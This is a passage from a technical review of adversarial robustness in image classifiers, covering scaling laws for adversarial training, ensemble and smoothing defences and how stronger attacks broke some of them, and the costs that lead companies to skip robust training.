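An epoch here means 50,000 images regardless of the size of the synthetic collection, so the two larger networks processed the same number of images. The switch added 4.6 points of robust accuracy without extra training compute. The same improvement would take about 800 times the compute under the law that Debenedetti and colleagues fitted. The smaller network matched its predecessor with a fifth of the training.

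Wang and colleagues also report that the new images eliminated robust overfitting. Over five runs of the smaller network, accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. If the larger network varies by a similar amount, chance cannot explain the failed reproduction's 3.7-point shortfall. Wang and colleagues' comparison lists a WideResNet-70-16 from another group that reached 63.74% with 1 million synthetic images and 400 epochs, so accuracy at that level is attainable with this budget.

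### Dividing compute between network and data

The most detailed scaling law is in Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They made 238 training runs, using more than 10²² FLOPs in total. The runs for the scaling law covered eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters, trained on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. Each network saw nearly all of its images only once. Before these runs, they searched over learning rates and batch sizes to choose the values for each dataset size.

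They also varied image quality, measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Zero is a perfect score. By cutting the number of diffusion steps, they produced datasets with scores from 35.54 down to 1.65. Their main law is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the TRADES loss on test images, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with a network and dataset of unlimited size. A is 6.69, α is 0.24 and β is 0.23, while B and E depend on image quality. For the highest-quality images, B is about 7.5 and E about 0.56.

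Training compute is proportional to N × D, and because the two exponents are nearly equal, the best split of a fixed budget makes the network and data terms about equal. The earlier record network had 267 million parameters and processed 100 million images, which gives a network term of 0.064 and a data term of 0.109, so the network was too large for its data. From the constants, the best split of the same budget is roughly 93 million parameters and 290 million images. If the budget grows tenfold, both numbers should grow about threefold.

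Bartoldson and colleagues tested the prediction with a network of 79 million parameters, trained on the same budget as the earlier record network. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.9 points more than the earlier network, with less than a third of the parameters and 70% less inference compute. They also matched the record with 20% fewer training FLOPs. Part of the improvement may come from the data, because they mixed images from three generators, two of them slightly better than EDM.

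Training a network smaller than the optimal size can be worthwhile if it will make many predictions. They estimate that halving the network's size requires only about 10% more training compute, because extra images make up for the missing parameters.

With a larger budget, about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, they trained the WideResNet-94-16 that later topped the RobustBench leaderboard. It has 366 million parameters and processed 500 million images during training, including repeats. The emissions formula from the earlier study gives about 3.5 tonnes of CO₂ for this run, but the run is far larger than those used to derive the formula, and the estimate assumes equally efficient GPUs.

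None of these budgets include the compute used to generate the images. Debenedetti and colleagues call it negligible because many training runs can share the same images, which is reasonable for a million images shared by half of 320 runs. It is less clearly negligible for hundreds of millions of images made for a few large runs. A diffusion model needs about 20 steps per image, each with at least one pass through the generator, while a ten-step TRADES update takes as much compute as about 27 forward passes per image. If the generator is about as large as the classifier, making an image could take nearly as much compute as training on it once.

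### Do the two laws agree?

To compare the two laws, the loss in the second has to become an accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line for this purpose:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

The table shows predictions from the published constants, with compute divided optimally between network and data. The first law gives accuracy under AutoAttack, and the second gives accuracy under 40-step PGD, which is usually about a percentage point higher.

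| Training compute (FLOPs) | Debenedetti and colleagues | Bartoldson and colleagues, best existing images | Bartoldson and colleagues, perfect images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 61.1% | 70.0% | 74.1% |
| 10²¹ | 62.6% | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| 10²² | 64.0% | 75.7% | 80.6% |
| 10³⁰ | 77.0% | 82.8% | 88.7% |
| Unlimited | No limit | 83.7% | 89.8% |

Under both laws, increasing compute alone is an inefficient way to improve robustness, but the predicted gains differ. Between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs, the second law predicts a gain of 3.3 points, more than twice the 1.4 points predicted by the first. The most likely reason is that the first study never used more than 1 million synthetic images. It used extra compute for bigger networks, more attack steps and more passes over the same images, whereas the second study also added new images. In theory, robust training needs unusually large amounts of data,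 so this difference should matter. The first study's weaker training code probably lowered its curve as well.

The second law has been more accurate at predicting what a well-designed run will achieve. It gives 73.7% for the record network, which scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, even though that run used several times as much compute as any run used to fit the law. It also predicted the loss fairly well for two sets of synthetic images that were not used in the fitting.

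Predictions for much larger budgets are far less certain. The first law assumes that a straight line on a logarithmic plot continues indefinitely, but it must fail somewhere because it eventually predicts accuracies above 100%. The second assumes that the loss approaches a fixed floor, and its estimate of that floor comes from networks whose loss was still well above it.

Bartoldson and colleagues tried three versions of their law and describe the conclusions as similar. For one set of high-quality images at 10²⁵ FLOPs, the versions predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63. By their own conversion from loss to accuracy, those losses correspond to accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79%. The most optimistic version is a power law with no floor on the loss. The plateau therefore depends partly on the chosen formula. The two versions with a floor also give different accuracy limits for perfect images, 89.8%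 and 86.8%.

Their best-known projection is that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or 3,000 years on 25,000 2024 data-centre GPUs. This assumes an unlimited supply of perfect synthetic images. On the published constants, the optimal network would have nearly 3 trillion parameters and train on about 45 trillion pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The projection also extrapolates from results spanning about three orders of magnitude of compute to nine orders of magnitude beyond them. Because a small change in the fitted floor would change the number of years enormously, the projection is best read as a sign that current methods will not reach human performance by scaling, rather than as an estimate of the time required.

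### The human comparison

The human level in that projection comes from a small experiment. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their own team to label the perturbed versions of the 2,629 test images that their record network got wrong under AutoAttack. The three averaged about 64% accuracy. If people correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the network got right, human accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, labelled 44% of the difficult images correctly.

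Some perturbed images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers (the three people and GPT-4) got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, for example because a horse had come to look like a dog. Leaving out all invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

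This finding challenges the usual assumption that a perturbation of 8/255 leaves the correct label unchanged. If the result holds up, a perfect score on the standard CIFAR-10 test is neither possible nor desirable. However, the count depends on the network under attack, because attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones.

The human estimate of 90.46% is also uncertain. The three labellers were wrong on 11% to 15% of the clean versions of the same images, depending on how one reads the reported drop of 25%. Roughly 3 to 4 of the 9.5 points that people lose therefore come from images that are hard to recognise at 32 by 32 pixels even without an attack. On the other hand, perturbations designed to fool people, which nobody tested, would presumably lower their score. The close match between the human estimate and the law's limit of 89.8% could be a coincidence.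 Taken literally, the two numbers conflict, since a network that follows the law would never reach 90.46%.

A network could also reach the human score without categorising images the way people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four robust ImageNet classifiers on 1,008 generated images. They adjusted each image until two of the classifiers confidently gave it different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty participants then chose between the two labels.

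Each classifier matched the participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. On every image exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with the participant, so the four must average about 50% however good they are. None did clearly better than the others, which is more informative because their AutoAttack accuracies ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that had not been used to make the images. These agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between participants.

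### ImageNet and web-scale data

On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports much larger gains from scaling than either CIFAR-10 law would predict. The networks are vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and process them together. To save compute, training starts with shrunken images and one or two PGD steps, then finishes with a short phase that uses full-resolution images and three steps. In one test, shrinking the images for the first phase cut that phase's compute by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by 2 points. The table shows accuracy under 20-step PGD as the network, the data and the length of training grow.

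| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | None | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | None | 11 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K (13 million images) | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 16 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M (400 million) | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

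With ImageNet alone, 11 times the compute added only 2.4 points, similar to the return on CIFAR-10. With more varied data, 77 times the compute added 15.7 points, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. Adding ImageNet-21K improved ViT-L by 1.4 points at the same compute.

The largest network, ViT-g, has a billion parameters and reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the previous best model. It used about 12 times as much compute as that model. Without the first phase, which is less compute-intensive, the run would have needed about 20 times more compute. The compute totals appear to leave out backward passes, so they are useful for comparing these networks with one another but not with the CIFAR-10 runs.

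Progress since then has been slower. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, scaled up both the network and the supply of synthetic images on ImageNet and reached 71.54% under AutoAttack, half a point more. Scaling up also created a new tuning problem. The training loss began to oscillate, which led to overfitting, and they had to develop strategies to control it.

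Many researchers still work at a much smaller scale because larger experiments take too much compute. *Generalist++* (2025) proposes a method for easing the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Its ImageNet experiments used a ResNet-50 and a slightly wider network, with three PGD steps instead of ten to save compute.

Scaling also seems to help against attacks that don't rely on access to the network's internals and aren't limited to small perturbations. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models, most of them without adversarial training, on images with overlaid shapes, corruptions and changes of style. Ten times as much training data was associated with a fall of 3.2 points in the attacks' average success rate, and ten times as many parameters with a fall of 13.4 points. These figures overlap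 because the larger models also tended to have more training data. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected set of images, and models trained on about 155 times as much web data did no better.

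## Ensembles and other defences that raise the cost of each prediction

Larger networks, ensembles of smaller networks, and defences that process the same image many times all take more compute to classify each image.

### Why perturbations transfer

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) builds on an explanation by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) of why attacks transfer between networks. Photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict the label but change under tiny perturbations. Networks trained separately on the same images tend to learn the same patterns, so a perturbation that exploits them in one network often works on another. Several defences therefore train the members of an ensemble to rely on different patterns.

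An ensemble of networks with different weaknesses protects better against an attacker who targets one network than against one who targets them all. Suppose network A looks only at the left half of a picture and network B only at the right half. Each gives the correct label a lead of 1 over the best wrong label, and the worst allowed perturbation of its half lowers that lead by 1.5. A perturbation made for A lowers A's lead to −0.5 but leaves B's at 1. The average lead is 0.25, so the ensemble is still correct. But the ℓ∞ radius limits each pixel separately, so an attacker who knows both networks can perturb both halves at once. The average lead is then −0.5, the same as for a single network under attack.

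Blocking transfer therefore does not by itself stop an attacker with full knowledge. Averaging helps against that attacker when the members' gradients conflict, meaning that a change to the input that harms one member helps another.

### The cost of N members

An ensemble of N equal networks needs N times the memory of one network and N times the compute, both for training and for each prediction. If a forward pass through one member takes 1 unit of compute, ordinary training takes 3 units per image and adversarial training with seven attack steps takes 24. Adversarial training of two members therefore takes 48 units per image, 16 times as much as ordinary training of one network.

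Much of this work can run in parallel. With one processor per member, a prediction takes about as long as the slowest member, though the hardware and electricity needed still grow with N. Members can train separately without any communication between processors, but if the training attack targets the whole ensemble, the processors must synchronise at every attack step to combine their outputs and gradients.

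### A penalty for similar wrong answers

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*. ADP trains the members of an ensemble to predict the same correct label but to spread their remaining probability over different wrong labels. This makes it harder for an attacker to get every member to predict the same wrong label.

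For each image, the method removes the correct label's probability from every member's output and rescales the remaining numbers into a vector of length 1. Diversity is the determinant of the matrix of inner products between these vectors. For two members whose vectors have cosine c, it is

1 − c²

which is 0 when their wrong answers match and 1 when they do not overlap. Training minimises

sum of the members' ordinary losses − α · (entropy of the average prediction) − β · log(diversity)

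Both weights are needed. Without the entropy term, the best solution for each member is to give the correct label all the probability, which leaves nothing to diversify. Pang and colleagues derive the confidence F that the members should ideally have in the correct label, for K members and L classes:

1/F = (α/K) · log( F(L − 1)/(1 − F) )

In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, with K = 3 and α = 2, this gives F ≈ 0.59. Each member should then assign a probability of about 14% to each of three wrong labels, to which the other members assign zero.

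The weight α has to change with the number of members, because the formula depends on α/K. The experiment with five members kept α at 2, which raises the ideal confidence to about 75% and so weakens the penalty. Matching the three-member ensemble would require α ≈ 3.3. The weaker penalty may be one reason ADP's advantage over ordinary ensembles was 25 points with three members but 7 with five, under ten-step PGD at a radius of 0.01.

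Computing the determinant and the inverse matrix for K members takes O(K³) operations, so doubling the number of members multiplies the operations by about eight. In practice this adds little computation, because K is tiny compared with the size of a network. ADP lengthened an epoch from 204 to 227 seconds with five members and from 692 to 744 seconds with 20. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong labels for each image, so at most nine vectors can be mutually orthogonal. With 20 members, the determinant is always zero and its logarithm is undefined unless the code adds a correction. The timing for 20 members therefore doesn't show that the penalty works at that size.

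### The re-evaluation

The three-member ADP ensemble had 48.4% accuracy under PGD at a radius of 0.01, or about 2.6 pixel levels. The attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the radius, so it could do little to correct a step in a poor direction. Tramèr and colleagues started with the original code and the original trained networks, then strengthened the attack in stages.

| Attack on the ADP ensemble | Accuracy |
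|---|---|
| Original PGD, ten steps | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Boundary attack added | 5% |
| Boundary attack repeated | 0% |

The boundary attack starts from a heavily distorted image that the ensemble misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the clean image. The first change was to the step size, and it alone removed almost half of the reported accuracy.

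Tramèr and colleagues also broke two ensembles built in other ways. Verma and Swami (2019) trained each member of their ensemble on a slightly different task. Its accuracy at a radius of 0.031 fell from a reported 57% to under 5%. The original attack had failed because the code calculated logarithms in a numerically unstable way. Sen and colleagues (2020) combined a full-precision network with two low-precision ones by majority vote. PGD on the average of the three networks' outputs reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 1.5% at the same radius.

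These results agree with *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), which found that combined defences were not significantly more resilient than their individual components when attacks targeted the combination. *ATHENA* (2020) concluded instead that a diverse set of weak defences can form a strong one. It tested ensembles of 2 to 14 defences drawn at random from a library of 22, and in one test the highest error rate fell from 50% to 26%. The disagreement is probably due to differences in the attacks used. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, point out that work of this kind relied on existing attack methods, which ADP also withstood.

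ADP might still help members that are already robust. In the original paper it raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ensemble from 32.8% to 36.2% at a radius of 0.02. The test used the same weak PGD, so the gain needs checking with a stronger attack.

### DVERGE

DVERGE targets the patterns that make each ensemble member vulnerable. For example, an optimiser slightly changes a photograph of a cat until one layer of member A produces much the same output as it does for a photograph of a ship. A person still sees a cat, but A is likely to classify the picture as a ship. The other members then train on this picture with the label "cat", so they learn not to rely on the patterns that misled A. Each member is used in turn to create such pictures, and each trains on the pictures created with the others.

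Yang and colleagues trained ensembles of three, five and eight small networks (ResNet-20s) on CIFAR-10. In the ensemble of three, only 3% to 6% of the perturbations that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. For GAL, a method that pushes the members' gradients apart, more than 80% transferred between two of the three members. Zimmer and Karame found that a low learning rate also reduces transfer, but it lowers clean accuracy more.

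In the test against attackers without access to the ensemble, each image had 30 attacked versions, made on three substitute ensembles with several attacks and two losses. An image counted as correct only if the ensemble classified all 30 versions correctly. One of the attacks, from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), randomly resizes and pads the image at each step so that the perturbation depends less on one network. DVERGE beat the other ensemble methods on this test, and adding members improved it further.

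Yang and colleagues described DVERGE's robustness against an attacker with full knowledge as still "quite low", as the example of the two half-pictures would suggest. Combining DVERGE with adversarial training gave higher clean accuracy and better resistance to transferred attacks than adversarial training alone, but it did worse under large perturbations by an attacker who knows the ensemble, because the members must divide their limited capacity between the two goals.

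DVERGE's most important setting is the radius used to create the misleading pictures. The best value was 0.07 for three members and 0.05 for five or eight, so changing the number of members can require a new search. Trying five radii at each of the three ensemble sizes would mean training 80 networks.

### An ensemble inside one network

Training cost grows faster than N for DVERGE, because every member trains on pictures made for every other member. With ten optimisation steps through half the network on average, creating the pictures costs about 15 units per member, and training on them costs 3(N − 1). The total is

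N · (15 + 3(N − 1))

or 63 units for three members and 288 for eight. Ten-step adversarial training of the same members would cost 99 and 264 units. DVERGE is therefore cheaper only for ensembles of up to six, if this estimate is right.

In *Ensemble-in-One*, Cai, Ning and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid most of these computing demands. They replaced each of the 21 convolutional layers of a ResNet-20 with two alternative copies. Choosing one copy at each layer defines a path through the network, giving 2²¹ (about 2 million) possible paths. At each training step, they picked three paths at random and treated them as the members of a DVERGE ensemble. After training, they kept a single path, fine-tuned it and used it alone. The next table shows how Cai and colleagues describe the growth of each computing demand.

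| Method | Memory | Training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP with N members | O(N) | O(N) | O(N) |
| GAL with N members | O(N) | O(N) | O(N) |
| DVERGE with N members | O(N) | O(N²) | O(N) |
| Ensemble-in-One | Below O(n) | O(p²) | O(1) |

Here n is the number of copies of each layer and p is the number of paths per training step. With n = 2 and p = 3, training takes about as much compute as training a three-member DVERGE ensemble, and prediction takes no more compute than with an ordinary ResNet-20.

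Increasing n from two to three lowered accuracy from 51.9% to 48.2% under 50-step PGD at a radius of 0.01, probably because each path then received less training. Increasing p improved robustness but slightly reduced clean accuracy.

Cai and colleagues report that their single path was more robust than ensembles of eight trained by earlier methods. However, they tuned their own method and downloaded the rival ensembles already trained. At a radius of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255, the path's accuracy under PGD was only 3.4%, far below that of any normal adversarially trained network. With adversarial training added, the method did no better than DVERGE. It defends against transferred perturbations with little computation, but it does not replace adversarial training.

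Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, make the members smaller instead. They start from one adversarially trained network and remove its least important weights, using four different measures of importance to create different members. They choose among the possible teams by a diversity score:

1 − (chance that two random members both fail) / (chance that one random member fails)

If a random member fails on 50% of attacked images and a random pair fails together on 40%, the score is 0.2. Eight candidates can form 247 teams, so choosing a team takes a small search. At prediction time, the program adds members only until the answer seems reliable enough. Jung and Song report predictions up to 1.86 times faster and better robustness than other pruned networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. An attacker could try to make the program stop too early, so a fair test must also attack the stopping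 rule.

### Two networks or one wider network

*Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) compares ensembles of WideResNet-28-10s with a single larger network, all trained on CIFAR-10 with seven-step attacks at 8/255. When an ensemble was trained jointly, each attack targeted the members' average prediction. The larger network was 1.5 times as wide as one member, so it had about 2.25 times the parameters and compute, slightly more than a two-member ensemble.

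| Model | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | 500-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 84% | 45% | 44% |
| One wider network | 85% | 47% | 47% |
| Two networks, trained separately | – | – | 47% |
| Two networks, trained jointly | 87% | 52% | 52% |
| Four networks, trained jointly | 88% | 52% | – |
| Two networks, no adversarial training | 95% | 38% | 2% |

The jointly trained pair beats the wider network by 5 points under the stronger attack and by 2 points on clean images. The separately trained pair only matches the wider network, so the advantage comes from joint training. The last row again shows that a short attack can overstate an ensemble's robustness.

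Joint training produces members that are less accurate alone than together. In the ensemble of four, individual members had between 49% and 79% clean accuracy, and between 24% and 44% accuracy under the strongest attack. The full ensemble reached 87.6% and 49.7%. Grefenstette and colleagues suggest that each member is more confident on images it handles well, and so has more influence on the ensemble's prediction for those images, but they did not test this.

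Their comparison has a weakness in its training settings, which were the same for all models. Training continued for about 1,280 epochs, although the learning rate last dropped at around epoch 230. Between its best checkpoint and the end of training, the wider network lost 3 points under 20-step PGD, while the pair lost none. The table uses the best checkpoints, which removes most of this effect, but better weight decay might still help one model more than the other. In *Bag of Tricks*, the effect of weight decay was larger than the pair's whole lead. The study also predates AutoAttack.

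Newer results are less favourable to ensembles, though they come from other kinds of model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) combined several image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into input for a language model. The least robust encoder limited the robustness of the whole system, whereas the jointly trained classifiers did better together than any one of them alone. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compared ensembles with larger single models at equal budgets, but measured ordinary loss rather than robustness. Most ensembles had a higher loss, although the paper's fitted laws predict that ensembles will have a lower loss beyond some scale.

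On this evidence, a separately trained ensemble is no better than a single larger network that uses the same compute. A jointly trained pair may be better, but the only support is one experiment from 2018 without equal tuning. Going from two members to four doubled the compute with almost no benefit. The most robust CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard are also single networks, so a larger network remains the safer choice against an attacker with full knowledge. There is a stronger case for a diverse ensemble if the attacker can only transfer perturbations and clean accuracy matters.

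### Certifying an ensemble

Jonas and Evans certified ensembles of small MNIST networks at a radius of 0.1. They considered three ways to combine the members:

- Averaging adds up the members' output scores and picks the highest.
- Majority voting needs more than half of the members to agree.
- Unanimity rejects the image unless all members agree.

An averaging ensemble is one large network with an extra linear layer, so existing verifiers can handle it. Its certificate also guarantees that no perturbation it covers can make every member predict the same wrong label, because the average would then predict that label too.

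Each member trained to resist attacks on only some of the digits. The table shows the best ensemble of each size.

| Members | Certified, averaging | Clean error, averaging | Certified, unanimity | Clean images rejected under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7% | 5.0% | – | – |
| 2 | 78.1% | 3.0% | 77.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 85.3% | 1.7% | 84.1% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 85.6% | 1.5% | 85.4% | 9.7% |

Increasing the ensemble from five members to ten doubles the computation for a gain of 0.3 points, which Jonas and Evans doubt is worthwhile. They did not compare the ensembles with a single network of the same total size, so part of the gain may come from the extra parameters. When all members must agree, the certificate also counts a rejected image as safe, so an attacker can still make the system refuse to answer.

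Jonas and Evans could certify almost nothing for majority voting with five members. Their method needs at least three members to be certifiable on the same image, but each member had learned to protect only two digits. An exact verifier could handle only two shallow networks, and they say that their methods cannot yet scale beyond tiny models.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs only one network but runs it many times. It adds random Gaussian noise to each copy of an image, classifies all the copies and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability p above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

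R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In the worst case, the network's decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the perturbation. The perturbation must then move the image by Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations before half of the noisy copies cross it.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the certificate uses a lower bound estimated from n copies. Suppose all n copies get the same label, and the certificate may be wrong with a probability of at most 0.001. The bound is the value of p at which such a run of agreement would have a chance of 0.001:

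pⁿ = 0.001

For n = 100, p is 0.933 and Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.5, so R is 0.375 when σ = 0.25. On CIFAR-10, dividing R by √3,072, or about 55, gives the change to each pixel value that the guarantee covers.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Certified Euclidean radius | Guaranteed change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.37 | 1.7 levels |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 | 2.8 levels |
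| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.80 | 3.7 levels |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 | 4.4 levels |

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), whose version of the method became standard, used 100,000 copies per certified image, which takes about 10¹⁵ FLOPs with a WideResNet-28-10. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 10¹⁹ FLOPs, about a fifth of the compute of the largest training run in Debenedetti and colleagues' grid. The network can process the copies in parallel, and a prediction without a certificate needs far fewer of them.

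Extra copies add little when the prediction is uncertain. If 80% of the copies agree, the certified radius is about 0.18 with 1,000 copies and 0.21 with 100,000. The noise level σ matters more. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, σ = 0.25 does not reach 8 levels, whereas σ = 0.5 reaches 8.8. More noise also makes the images harder to classify, so a larger σ trades accuracy for radius, much as a larger training radius does in adversarial training. Jonas and Evans exclude this kind of defence from their framework because its guarantee is only probabilistic.

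### Purification by a diffusion model

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. It uses a generative model to move the image back towards the distribution of clean images. With a diffusion model, the program first adds noise to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise step by step and passes the result to the classifier. The main setting is the amount of noise, because too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much erases the object in the picture.

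Each denoising step needs at least one pass through the diffusion model. If that model is as large as the classifier, a prediction with 100 steps takes at least 101 times as much computation as the classifier alone. Unlike the passes in an ensemble or randomised smoothing, the steps must run one after another, so extra processors do not shorten the wait for a single image.

Testing the defence takes even more computation. An attacker with full knowledge has to compute gradients through every denoising step and, because the noise is random, average them over several runs. With 20 runs per gradient, as in AutoAttack's version for randomised defences, each attack step takes about 2,000 times as much computation as on the classifier alone. At that rate, the 11.8-hour AutoAttack evaluation of a WideResNet-28-10 would take more than two and a half years on the same GPU. Researchers therefore have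 a strong incentive to use fewer images or weaker attacks.

The benefit of extra compute at prediction time also seems to depend on how the model was trained. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studied models that take both images and text. One model's image encoder had received only light adversarial training, at a radius of 2/255. Extra compute made this model little more robust to attacks at a radius of 64/255, but it did help at 16/255, which is closer to the training radius.

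## Evidence from industry and deployed language models

The cost of training, tuning and running robust networks may partly explain why few companies use them. In interviews, practitioners mention money, but they also doubt that anyone will attack them, lack usable tools and fear losing accuracy. Developers of large language models face a more visible threat, and at least one has accepted a recurring increase in computation to counter it.

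### Why practitioners do without defences

Survey questions usually cover adversarial machine learning as a whole. This includes adversarial examples, called evasion in the surveys, as well as poisoning (tampering with the training data), model theft and leaks of private data.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. About half (49.6%) rated the likelihood of an attack in the next 12 months as low or very low, and 17.2% rated it as high or very high. Twenty-four had seen someone get around one of their AI systems, but only five described an attack on the machine learning itself. Three of those five cases were evasion, and participants doubted that two of the three were deliberate.

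Those who considered evasion irrelevant mostly wrote that an attacker could not reach the data (11 replies), that the attack did not fit their application (10) or that nobody would have a motive (7). Some of this confidence may come from unfamiliarity, because participants who said they knew about such attacks were significantly more worried. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) also found little concern in earlier interviews with 15 practitioners, nine of whom believed they already used techniques that worked as defences.

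Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations, most of them in security-sensitive fields such as healthcare and finance. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning and only two chose adversarial examples. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not have the right tools to secure their systems. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to it. Ten used machine learning as a service from a cloud provider, so they often could not decide whether to train a robust model.

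In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) asked 21 data scientists and engineers what stood in the way of defences. Only one had ever implemented any. Participants mentioned short deadlines, unclear responsibility, research papers that were hard to apply and a lack of ready-made software. One, who worked for a defence contractor, thought a company would need three or four specialists and millions of dollars a year. In the quoted complaints about cost, participants mentioned staff and time but not the computation needed for training.

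Computation and tuning may still be major obstacles, because people who have never tried to train a robust model have not yet had to pay for the computation or search for good settings. The interviews explain why companies do not start, but not how many would give up later because of the cost.

Grosse and colleagues have some indirect evidence that money is not the main obstacle to adopting protective measures. If it were, larger organisations should have more of them, but the number of measures did not rise significantly with the size of the organisation. It did rise with past incidents, expected risk and experience with AI. However, the measures counted included documentation and incident response plans, which cost far less than adversarial training.

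Practitioners also worried about losing accuracy. One of Mink and colleagues' participants said a bank would not accept it, because less accurate predictions lose money, while another thought customers would accept it if the threat were serious enough. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, asked 12 professionals what they thought security practices would affect most. They report that 68%, presumably eight people, chose accuracy, and that money mattered less to participants than ethics or convenience. Twelve people are too few to represent an industry, and the question was about security practices in general.

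### When a robust model is worth its cost

Accuracy and threat belong in the same calculation, because a robust model makes more ordinary mistakes in exchange for stopping attacks. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put both into a simple formula. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model is as accurate under attack as it is otherwise. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

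z = A · p

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacked, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

The assumption about accuracy under attack is far too generous for image classifiers. If C is the robust model's clean accuracy, R its robust accuracy, and an error under attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the condition becomes

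(1 − p) · (A − C) = r · p · R

The left side counts extra ordinary errors, and the right side counts attacks stopped, weighted by their cost. The table gives break-even points for the best undefended CIFAR-10 classifier (A = 99.5%) and the WideResNet-94-16 that led the leaderboard in April 2026 (C = 93.68%, R = 73.71% under AutoAttack).

| Cost of an error under attack, relative to an ordinary error | Share of inputs that must be attacks |
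|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% |
| 10 | 0.78% |
| 100 | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | 0.008% |

A fraud detector could plausibly pass this test, since it faces people with a motive to fool it and a missed fraud can be expensive. A sales forecast that uses a company's own records would almost never pass. Several of Mink and colleagues' participants worked on such forecasts, so their lack of interest in defences may be reasonable.

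Raff and colleagues then add the cost of training. If D is the additional training cost divided by the number of predictions the model will make, and all errors again cost the same, the robust model pays off only when an error costs more than

D / (A·p − z)

Suppose robust training costs an extra $10,000, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 2% of inputs are attacks and the robust model loses one percentage point of accuracy. Over 100 million predictions, the extra cost per prediction, D, is a hundredth of a cent, and the robust model pays off if an error costs more than about one cent. Over 100,000 predictions, D is 10 cents and the threshold rises to about $11. Training cost can therefore determine whether robust training is worthwhile for a model that makes few predictions, but it hardly matters for one in heavy use.

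The loss of accuracy does not shrink with use in this way. If z is larger than A·p, the robust model loses money on every prediction, even if training is free. Most companies would therefore benefit more from a smaller loss of clean accuracy than from cheaper training.

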